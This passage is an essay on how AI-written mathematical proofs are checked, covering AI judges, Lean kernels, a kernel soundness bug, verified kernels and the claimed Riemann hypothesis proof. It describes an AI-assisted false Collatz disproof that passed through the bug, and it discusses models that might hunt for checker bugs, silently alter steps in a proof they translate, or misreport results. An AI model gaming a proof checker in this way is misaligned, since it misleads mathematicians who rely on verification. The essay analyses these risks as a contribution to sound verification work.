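An AI judge made a comparable mistake in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times. Each proof could use only Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and earlier propositions.

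They mainly wanted to know whether AI proofs have a style of their own. For each proposition, they compared two proofs by dividing the number of sources both cited by the number that either cited. The average was about 0.68 between AI runs but 0.37 between an AI proof and the one in Thomas Heath's classic English translation. About 40% of the AI's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in Heath. The models tended to argue from these where Heath cites a later theorem. Telling another model, GPT-6 Astra, to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

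A reviewer who compares such proofs with Heath's must therefore not treat every difference as an error. The study's AI judge had instructions to presume that a proof was valid and to report only certain kinds of defects. It still flagged 29 errors in the 1,395 proofs, including some from a separate check of the geometry. Two of the paper's authors, both with mathematical training, reviewed all 29, confirming 26 and overturning three.

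All three false objections concerned Propositions 9.9 and 9.10, which are about sequences that start at 1 and multiply by the same number at each step. If the second number is a square, as in 1, 4, 16, 64, all the numbers are squares. The AI had proved the statements it received, but the judge reported a missing case because Heath's proofs also deal with cubes. Heath's translation states both propositions for cubes as well, in a second sentence that the study's versions apparently lacked. The experts were right that the AI's proofs were complete for the statements it received, though the judge's objection would have been valid for Euclid's full propositions.

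The number of errors the judge missed is less certain. The experts read only 18 of the 371 proofs it had accepted as taking a genuinely different route from Heath's. They found no errors, but with a sample that small, up to about 15% of the 371 could be wrong. The experts also saw the judge's explanation of each alleged error, which may have made them more likely to agree with the judge.

Li and colleagues then gave the model a summary of each confirmed error and asked for a new proof, repeating this until none of the 26 errors remained. Trying again without feedback would probably have fixed some of them, since no proposition had gone wrong in all three runs and only four had gone wrong in two. When a proof failed in one run, the other runs succeeded about 85% of the time. At that rate, new attempts alone might have fixed about 22 of the 26.

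## What checking in Lean settled for OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

When OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October 2026, and when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people deciding what to believe looked first for Lean code. How much they could conclude from the code depended on what its formal statements meant and whether Lean had bugs.

### How a kernel reaches its verdict

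Lean stores a proof as one large expression built from smaller ones. Each piece has a type, which records what it establishes, such as "6 is even". A lemma works like a function, so a lemma about squares might take evidence that a number is even and return evidence that its square is even. If a proof applies this lemma to evidence that 6 is even, Lean's kernel computes that the result has the type "36 is even". If it applies the lemma to evidence that 7 is odd, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel checks the whole expression this way and accepts it if its type is the statement of the theorem.

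In Lean, the false proof that b must be 0 whenever a² − ab = a² − b² would fail at the step that cancels a − b. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has a lemma for canceling a common factor, but it requires a proof that the factor isn't zero, and no such proof exists when a = b. The Gap Lemma in Chang's Collatz project would have failed too, because its proof covered only one of four possible remainders.

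Lean checks a proof the same way no matter who or what wrote it. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. An AI model can reach a proof by any amount of trial and error, and its failed attempts waste only time.

Running the kernel again on the same file also gives the same result, barring a hardware fault or a lack of memory, because the kernel follows fixed rules. Its result has therefore converged after one run. A language model normally picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so it may accept a proof on one run and reject it on the next.

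That alone doesn't make the verdict correct. A language model set to always pick the most likely word will also tend to repeat its verdict, including any mistakes, and a kernel with a bug will accept the same false proof every time. The kernel is the main reply to the regress of checks on checks because its rules are few and the same for every proof. People can study those rules once, and anyone can use them to write another kernel, which provides a new test that rerunning the first kernel doesn't.

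### One sign error, three withdrawals

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three came with Lean code.

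Lean is good at stopping this kind of error. If a proof expands (x − 1)(x + 1) as x² + 1, a tired reader may not notice, but that equation can't be formally proved, because at x = 1 it would give 0 = 2. Formal versions of the two later papers also could not have compiled without importing the construction from the first. A wrong sign can still survive in a definition or in the theorem's statement, where it changes what is proved.

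The withdrawals are only weak evidence that Lean helped. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error placed at random would more likely than not have been in one of those. The withdrawals also don't give an error rate for the papers without Lean code, since nobody could have read more than a few of them in a day. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

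### What "checked in Lean" can mean

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask before believing a paper because of its Lean code: whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean.

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a Lean statement can fail to match the theorem it is meant to express. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. His Lean version is false, though it looks right at first glance, because its variables range over ℕ, which in Lean includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement because it is well formed.

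This slip is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no proof and anyone who tried to write one would soon find out why. A slip that makes a statement too easy is worse. Kontorovich reprints a dialogue that the mathematician Timothy Gowers imagined in 2000. In it, a mathematician fixes a percentage and asks a computer whether, for every large enough N, any set containing at least that percentage of the numbers from 1 to N must include three numbers of the form a, a + d, a + 2d. The computer says yes, because one can choose any a in the set and let d = 0. The mathematician had meant that d isn't zero, and with that condition the statement is a substantial theorem proved by Klaus Roth. If someone forgot the condition in Lean, every kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof, but it wouldn't prove Roth's theorem.

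Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 (13%) where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, without restrictions, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the translations into Lean were finished. But a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

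Compiling a big project isn't trivial. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Code can also compile without proving what it seems to prove. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, "sorry", and anyone can declare a new axiom, including one that asserts the theorem itself. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes both the placeholder and any added axioms. A file might also redefine a familiar term, so that its theorem only looks like the famous one. People can rule this out by writing the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib and having a program compare the two statements.

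By mid-November, people had not answered all four questions for many of OpenAI's papers. Buzzard says on Xena that he has no reason to expect any of the tests to fail.

### Statements too long to read

A program can compare two formal statements, but it takes a reader to check that a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. Any mathematician who knows Lean can do this for a two-line statement. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, recently took more than 10,000 lines of Lean.

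Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups raises the same problem. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called the sporadic groups. The definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard says on Xena that he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

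That argument holds for some typing errors but not others. If an error replaced one sporadic group with a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the formal theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if an error made an entry fit far too many groups, the theorem would become easier to prove, and a successful proof would be no evidence against the error.

The obvious way to get the 5,600 lines read is to ask an AI model, which again relies on AI review. The model has to judge whether the Lean code and the prose mean the same thing. It can overlook a missing condition, and a second model may overlook the same one.

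Even when most translations are correct, a large share of the resulting proofs can be about the wrong problem, because mistranslated problems are often easy to prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company translates 1,000 open problems into Lean and gets 960 right. Its model then proves 20 of those 960, which are hard, and 20 of the 40 mistranslated ones. Half of its formal proofs are about the wrong problem, although 96% of the translations were correct. This may have affected the earlier search, which settled formal versions of seven Erdős problems but unambiguously resolved only four.

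People can check part of the comparison formally by testing a statement on cases where they know the answer. For example, the set containing only the number 5 does not contain three different, evenly spaced numbers. If Lean can prove that this set contains a progression a, a + d, a + 2d, someone forgot to exclude d = 0. Like a search for counterexamples, these tests find an error only if someone thinks of the right case.

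Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do that for every case, so by their argument none can translate every mathematical text faithfully. But this result is about all possible texts, and doesn't limit how often a model translates ordinary statements correctly. In practice, a mathematician who finds a statement ambiguous can often ask the person who wrote it.

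### A false disproof that two kernels accepted

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains what went wrong.

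The bug involved types defined partly in terms of themselves. A family tree, for example, is a person and a list of smaller family trees. The kernel rewrites such a definition into simpler ones before checking it. If the definition had a parameter that none of its data used, the rewriting dropped the parameter before the kernel could check it. An invalid expression in that parameter could be used to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture. The part of Lean that processes ordinary files would have caught the expression, but in Kumar's proof the definition went straight to the kernel.

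On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

Nanoda did check the expression that the official kernel skipped, but accepted it because of an unrelated bug. A fix for that bug already existed, but the copy of nanoda used to check the proof was a week out of date. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

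In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as evidence against relying on second kernels. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Storing a complete proof so that another program can check it also uses a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find, when your car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. Other proof assistants don't need to store proofs, because they allow only the kernel's rules to create theorems.

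Two days later, the de Moura postmortem gave some examples to the contrary. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI model specialized in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. Because these came from a deliberate search, they don't show that a second kernel has ever kept anyone from accepting a false theorem in practice, but they do show that the two programs mostly fail in different places, whereas language models often fail in the same ones. Kumar's false proof needed two separate bugs in combination, and it no longer worked on nanoda once nanoda was updated.

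Kernels used to check each other still need to be written independently. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because that part of it was translated from the official code, so running both would not have exposed the bug.

Errors outside the logic of Lean's kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical few-line proof of the theorem with Lean's check marks next to it, so it would have looked checked to a person reading the screen. The cause was a function for extracting part of a text, which malfunctioned at extremely large positions in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

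All this matters more if someone is looking for bugs to exploit. A model trying to write an honest proof is very unlikely to stumble on a bug that needs a specially built definition, but a model that only has to get its proof accepted might search for one. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try this on Lean without being explicitly asked to.

### A kernel with its own correctness proof

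After the false disproof, Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a checker that required less trust. His first attempt justified each of its steps separately in set theory, which was too slow. His next, con-leche, has a single proof that covers every result it gives. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) credits Claude with writing both the program and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision.

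The theorem about con-leche is that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, one can read every definition it accepts as a description of certain sets, and every theorem as a true statement about them. A contradiction isn't true of anything, so con-leche can't accept one. This rules out the kind of mistake that let the Collatz disproof through, and also addresses the worry that Lean's rules might themselves be inconsistent.

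The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that a consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians already rely on set theory, so an inconsistency in it would affect much more than Lean.

The official kernel also checked the proof that con-leche is correct, so a bug in that kernel could matter here. It would matter only if the correctness proof happened to depend on the bug, and the proof of the new theorem under review can't influence that. Other kernels can check the correctness proof as well.

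A fault in Lean's compiler could still make the compiled con-leche behave differently from the source code that the theorem is about. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two programs use different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same fault.

The added safety doesn't slow checking. According to de Moura, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, using about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

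### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean without a readable paper. He called the argument "incredibly long at the moment". Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a referee almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

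The statement, by contrast, takes a minute to read. The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number s and returns another, and its zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. In Mathlib's version, if zeta is zero at s, s is not of the form −2(n + 1) for any n in ℕ, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It uses n + 1 because ℕ starts at 0. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value for every input.

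People had written this statement for Mathlib, a general library, and experts in number theory and Lean had vetted it, so this check did not rely on an AI translation of the theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, goes through Buzzard's four questions and certifies the proof as correct.

| Buzzard's question | What people checked | Result |
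|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem people mean? | Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis | Experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled the library | No errors, and everyone got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement | Exact match |
| Does it rely on a bug in Lean? | The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several others read the exported proof | All accepted it |

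The kernels checked an export, a file that contains the finished proof as plain data and so can't interfere with the machine checking it. Lean code from an unknown source could in principle interfere, because compiling it means running it.

The export also matters because the library uses Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the fault that Ilunga describes, so a clean compile alone would have been slightly weaker evidence than it seems. Nanoda is written in Rust and doesn't depend on Lean's text functions.

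Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had all 175,187 files compiled on the afternoon of the release (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Nanoda took 28 minutes to accept the exported proof, and con-leche took a little over three. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, so nobody had tampered with the definition of the zeta function.

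A few checks ended without a verdict. lean4lean reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files, then accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped because they didn't support one construction in the proof, but a newer con-leche accepted it. Sutherland recorded these as incomplete checks, not as rejections. The system that once stored a failed call to Claude as a vote against a proof had wrongly treated a missing verdict as a rejection.

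Sutherland ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. So did Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026). The company's model was therefore helping to check its own proof, but its job was to start programs and collect their output. Both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the checks, so if an agent had misreported a result, dozens of other people would have gotten a different one.

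Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. It proves the same five theorems, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. According to Rubinstein, the theorem statements are identical to the originals, and six kernels accepted the short version after five hours.

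Sernau and colleagues produced the short version by rewriting the original, so it isn't an independent proof, but it does provide some further evidence that the original is correct. If the long version had depended on an undiscovered bug somewhere in its 17 million lines, the rewrite would have had to preserve that bug, and six kernels would have had to miss it again. The first day's checks had already made such a bug very unlikely, so the short version is probably more useful for learning how the proof works than for confirming it.

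In the same week, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft, written in ordinary prose by Alessandro Masullo, that also claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems within hours. AI review was useful here because one good objection is enough to reject a proof, but it could hardly have certified 250,000 pages in a day.

### What formal proof costs

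Kontorovich would rather have an AI that writes ten papers a year with formal proofs than one that writes 100 papers a day and gets one of them wrong. His condition is that he has learned to read the formal statements well enough to know that they express what he wants. Errors don't accumulate over a long argument checked by a kernel, because each one stops the proof until somebody fixes it.

This was mostly a hope when Kontorovich wrote it in September 2025. He couldn't even state most of the theorems he cared about in Lean, and new mathematics seemed to be growing faster than the formal libraries.

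AI has since made translation into Lean much easier. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports that he and a collaborator got two of their papers into Lean within about a month in early 2026, with models writing the code. More than a dozen of their colleagues have done the same with their own papers. Taylor calls himself probably the worst student in the Lean course he took, but says that about ten hours of class were enough for him to check that his papers were formalized correctly. He now also uses Lean in the middle of projects. When a paper runs over 100 pages and has five or six parts, he can rely on a part that has been checked and take more risks with the rest.

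So Kontorovich's condition seems easy to meet when someone knows the subject and the definitions are short or already in the library. It's much harder to meet for the Hodge conjecture. Taylor was checking his own theorems, whose meaning he already knew.

Checking also requires more and more computing. De Moura says that one recent project has passed 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. Exporting everything and rechecking it with external kernels isn't practical at that size. The export for the Riemann hypothesis already unpacks to about 62 gigabytes, so Paulson's complaint about memory has some merit. If independent checks required too much computing to run, people would again have to trust a single kernel.

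Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are more worried about code that nobody uses. After Math, Inc. produced AI-written Lean proofs of sphere-packing results, the people already working on a careful formalization tried to clean up the code, but found it better to discard it and redo the work properly, still with AI's help. Nobody had seriously doubted those theorems, or Fermat's Last Theorem, so confirming them again added little. Avigad and colleagues think a bad formalization of known results is worse than none, and that such formalizations are valuable mainly when people can build on them.

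Confirming a new theorem is very valuable in itself. Of the five questions that Fukui assigns to a referee, two can be settled this way: a kernel check shows whether the argument has gaps, and careful statement matching shows whether it proves what it claims. People must still decide whether the result matters, whether others can use it and who deserves credit. For instance, Stephen Miller's complaint that OpenAI had presented his argument as its own would stand even if every kernel accepted the proof.

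A formal proof also doesn't show that the informal proof published with it is correct. OpenAI announced in 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, have solutions that blow up in finite time, and it published both an informal proof and a Lean version. Avigad and colleagues see little doubt that the result is correct, even though they find the informal proof mostly incomprehensible. Bastounis and colleagues show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the informal one. Both can be right, because a model translating a proof succeeds as soon as Lean accepts any proof of the theorem, and it may repair or replace a step without saying so. The theorem is then established, but the informal proof could still contain an error because Lean hasn't checked that version.

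## Whether AI explanations of AI proofs can agree

Mathematicians can be certain that a theorem is true without knowing why. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". (Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for the written proof turned out to be a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000.)

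Models can also write explanations, and other models can review them, but it's less clear what agreement would mean for explanations than for proofs. If two reviewers disagree about whether a proof is correct, at least one of them is wrong, but two people can explain the same proof quite differently and both do it well.

### Two good explanations can differ

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston lists seven ways to think about the derivative, which measures how fast a function changes. They include the slope of a tangent line, the speed at one instant, what the graph looks like under an increasingly powerful microscope, and a set of rules for calculating, such as that x² has derivative 2x. He then jumps to number 37, which involves a "Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle", to show that one person's clear mental image intimidates another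 person. Thurston adds that the differences between such ideas start to disappear once someone turns them into precise formal definitions. So a formal proof may not contain enough information to determine which explanation its readers need.

*When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (Lehalle, 2026) makes a similar point about Pythagoras's theorem, a² + b² = c². One proof compares areas. Four copies of the triangle fit inside a square of side a + b and leave a tilted square of side c in the middle, so (a + b)² = 2ab + c². Another proof uses similar triangles. A line from the right angle, perpendicular to the longest side, cuts that side into pieces of length a²/c and b²/c, which add up to c. If one model explains the theorem with areas and another with similar triangles, both explanations are valid, and there is no reason to replace either with the other. A loop that required the models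 to agree could keep switching between the two explanations forever.

Lehalle thinks a paper should also tell readers which weak steps keep the result from being stronger and which steps are strong enough to reuse elsewhere. Lehalle calls these judgments subjective, but later work can confirm them. For example, a later paper greatly improved OpenAI's bound for entangled games, mainly by making one wasteful step more efficient. An explanation that pointed to that step would have been useful, and others could have confirmed that.

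### Faithful to the proof, or helpful to the reader

An explanation is faithful if it describes the argument that the proof actually uses. Whether it helps is a separate matter, and depends on who is reading. For example, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026), in *Explorable Proofs*, use the theorem that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a square number. The proof multiplies the outer two numbers to get p = n² + 3n, and the inner two to get p + 2. The whole expression is then p(p + 2) + 1, which equals (p + 1)². Here are four ways someone might explain it:

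| Explanation | Is it faithful to this proof? | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|
| The two products always differ by 2, and numbers that differ by 2 multiply to one less than a square | Yes | Most readers can see where the square comes from |
| Multiply everything out and compare it with (n² + 3n + 1)² | No, although the argument is correct | It confirms the result but makes it look like luck |
| Some algebra turns the expression into a square | Yes, as far as it goes | Hardly |
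| Adding 1 to the product of four evenly spaced numbers gives a square | No, and it's false | It's easy to remember, but 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 is 106 |

A proof checker such as Lean can help with part of this. If someone formalized the claim that the two products always differ by 2, Lean would accept a correct proof of it, and it would reject any proof of the false claim in the last row. But Lean has no rule for deciding that the difference of 2 is the main idea.

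An explanation based on a formal version of a proof can differ from the original proof. Kambhamettu and colleagues had a model translate into Lean a proof that n² − 1 is a multiple of 8 for every odd n. The written proof factors n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean version substitutes 2k + 1 for n. Both work, but an explanation based on the Lean code would puzzle a reader following the written proof.

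### What AI-written exposition tends to hide

Idrissi is much less impressed by models' exposition than by their other help. Each paragraph looks reasonable, but the text as a whole lacks direction. Elementary details take up several paragraphs, while the key point is "hidden in a turn of phrase". A reviewer who reads such a text paragraph by paragraph may find nothing to object to.

This is one mathematician's experience, but the First Proof referees made much the same complaint about AI proofs. Even a proof with no gaps can be unhelpful. Abouzaid and colleagues describe solutions to problem 6 that were essentially flawless but had "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

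Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, suspects that training is the cause, because a model has seen routine steps many times but has never seen the new step. This is plausible but untested. Another possible reason, according to Li and colleagues, is that AI proofs tend to argue from basic assumptions instead of known theorems. They point out that readers who know this can allow for it.

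#### A correct proof that people had to rewrite

*Iteris* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the AI's proof was right but hard to read. Iteris is a research system based on GPT-5.5 that did more than a hundred rounds of work on each of two open problems. One was about a standard method for picking a few columns from a large matrix.

Each column of the matrix can be pictured as an arrow. The method takes the longest arrow first, then repeatedly adds the one that sticks out furthest from those already chosen. Ideally the chosen arrows point in clearly different directions, because calculations with nearly parallel arrows are unstable. For example, making (0, 1) from (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) takes −100 of the first and 100 of the second, which multiplies any error in either arrow by 100. The question was whether the method reliably avoids this when the matrix's rows are perpendicular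 to each other and have length 1. Iteris found a family of such matrices for which it fails badly.

The AI first tried to prove that the method works, and the smallest cases looked promising. With three chosen columns, it found a quantity that its argument couldn't control, and it built a counterexample around that weakness. Chen and colleagues found the construction correct but the proof "circuitous", and they restructured it substantially. Their version starts with nearly dependent columns that the method will choose. It then adds other columns, each too short for the method to pick, to satisfy the conditions on the rows.

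A summary that followed Iteris's own route would have been faithful to the search, but a reader doesn't need the search to understand why the counterexample works. Although Lean accepted a proof of the core statement, people still had to rewrite the exposition and check that the formal theorem matched the one in the paper. On the other problem, they found an error, a claim about the speed of convergence that relied on an unjustified assumption.

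### What readers learn

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested whether an AI tool for explaining proofs helps readers. The tool links a proof's ordinary text to a Lean version written by a model. Readers can choose a number, see every step worked out for it, and find out which step fails if the number violates an assumption. Sixteen computer science students studied two theorems with this tool and two others with a plain written proof and the chatbot Gemini. They had 15 minutes for each pair of theorems and then answered questions from memory.

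Answers averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the linked proofs, compared with 1.67 without them. An instructor who didn't know which tool each student had used preferred the descriptions written after using the linked proofs, in 78% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. Students who used the linked proofs were no better at putting the steps of a proof back in order.

One question was how to generalize the theorem about four consecutive numbers. The number to add depends on the spacing. For a spacing of 2 it is 16, so 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 is 121, or 11². A student who had used the linked proof saw that the added number has to change, but a student who had used the chatbot thought there would still be "a + 1 in the end". This kind of question is useful because a reader who has only memorized the explanation will probably get it wrong.

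The study is small, and every student had AI help both times, so it can't show whether a chatbot is better than no AI help. The benefit may also come from working through examples, whether a person or an AI prepares them. Kambhamettu and colleagues mention an earlier tool, e-Proofs, that students liked but that didn't measurably improve their comprehension.

Asking readers whether they understood is therefore not enough. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested AI-written explanations of charts that show how a model reaches its predictions. With the explanations, people rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust 0.26 points higher. The analysis suggests that their trust rose because they felt they understood. An explanation that reads well but misses the point might also raise both ratings.

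It is unclear whether anyone has tested how faithful a summary of a proof remains when models summarize it repeatedly, but small omissions may add up. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a theorem has ten conditions and each new summary has a 10% chance of dropping each remaining condition. After five rounds, the chance that all ten are still there is about 0.5%. Models that see only the previous summary cannot recover what is missing. The summaries could still converge, perhaps on a statement as vague as "some algebra turns the expression into a square", which later models would leave unchanged. Researchers could test this by comparing each summary with the original proof and giving readers new cases to work out.

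### Does a proof have to give people insight?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think explanation is part of proof itself. They think proofs are special because anyone with the necessary knowledge can in principle check one without trusting anybody else, which requires a proof to be intelligible and shareable. The magazine's introduction to their essay sums up their definition of a proof as something shareable and intelligible that gives people insight, and adds that the AI "proofs" have done none of this.

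One difficulty is that insight comes in degrees and depends on the reader. If only three experts understand an argument, it's not obvious whether it counts as a proof. A Lean file might also fail to be a proof today and become part of one next year, when somebody explains it. De Toffoli and Duede could accept this, since they ask what mathematicians should want from proofs. But then a text that falls short of that ideal may still establish its theorem.

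In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do what mathematicians want from it. They discuss Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that can determine whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people develop new methods and concepts while looking for proofs. Flawed proofs can be valuable for the same reason. Euler's argument about solids is a plausible example, since mathematicians learned a great deal from the counterexamples to it.

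People on this side of the debate often cite Thurston, but his position is more moderate. He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-color theorem had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. In his view, people also wanted to understand the proof. This treats truth and understanding as separate goods, and it doesn't imply that the computer proof wasn't a proof.

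Thurston also had a stake in the debate. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized him for announcing a major theorem without fully publishing the proof. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power shouldn't assume other people's needs are like his own.

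#### The value of knowing the answer

Idrissi agrees with much of what Thurston says but insists that knowing a statement is true has value, "sometimes enormous", even if the proof gives little insight. If an AI settled a question that had bothered Idrissi for years, Idrissi would welcome the answer but consider the work unfinished until someone understood what made it true.

The generalized Riemann hypothesis shows how people can use a result without understanding its proof. It implies that every odd composite number n fails the Miller–Rabin test for some base below 2(ln n)². An odd number that passes for every base up to that limit is therefore proved prime, whereas passing for randomly chosen bases only makes it very likely to be prime. For a 617-digit number, this means testing about four million bases. Other methods can already certify primes of that size, so the practical gain is small,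 but turning "very likely" into "proved" this way requires only that the hypothesis is true.

Fukui calls the understanding that is still missing an "understanding debt". The theorem can be established without that understanding, but a method can't be carried over to the next problem until someone understands why it works. Three days after the Lean community certified the Riemann proof, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, a large open collaboration, with a human-readable proof as one of its goals. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao asks mathematicians to give more weight to "proof digestion" and less to being first.

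### Could a model mean something else by "plus"?

Tanswell and Berg have a more radical objection, which applies to AI proofs, to checks of them and, by extension, to explanations. A model learns from a finite number of examples, and any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. They borrow an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, an operation called "quus" that gives the same results as addition until the total passes some enormous number that nobody has reached in practice, and different results after that. A model that had learned quus would pass every test so far. A model might even have learned that 2 + 2 is 4 except on line 1,389 of a proof. Even a perfect record can therefore make people only very confident, not certain, that a model uses their concepts. They compare this confidence, which falls short of a mathematical proof, to the confidence that a number is prime after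 it passes the Miller–Rabin test.

People learn from finitely many examples too. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows such misunderstandings to be rare and easy to correct, whereas models are more like an alien intelligence and have already behaved strangely. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how often models go wrong, which experiments can measure. Many of the failures they describe are from much older models, such as ones that could prove that √2 is irrational but not that √3 is. They say their conclusion would hold for arbitrarily reliable models, but they also accept that the mere possibility of error can't rule out mathematical justification, since otherwise nobody would have any.

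A strange concept can also make a proof wrong only if it leads to an error in the written text. If a model writes 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389, a careful reader can find the mistake without knowing what the model "meant". Tanswell and Berg seem to accept that a proof people can check in the usual way would be justified whoever wrote it, but they doubt that people can check a long AI proof this way. Referees often look at the overall idea and trust the author with routine passages, whereas a model can make mistakes anywhere. As models improve, errors become rarer and readers find it harder to stay alert for them.

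This is a real problem, and the flawed AI proofs that passed several reviews are evidence of it. People also miss errors in long human proofs, though. The problem gives mathematicians a reason to put more effort into checking, but it doesn't show that a proof which passes provides a different kind of justification.

#### Where the argument leaves formal proofs and explanations

Tanswell and Berg think that formal proof doesn't solve the problem, because a model still translates the informal argument. They are right that a failed translation provides little evidence about the original proof, and that a successful one may have changed the theorem or added an assumption. They conclude that people would have to inspect the formal proof, which is even harder to read.

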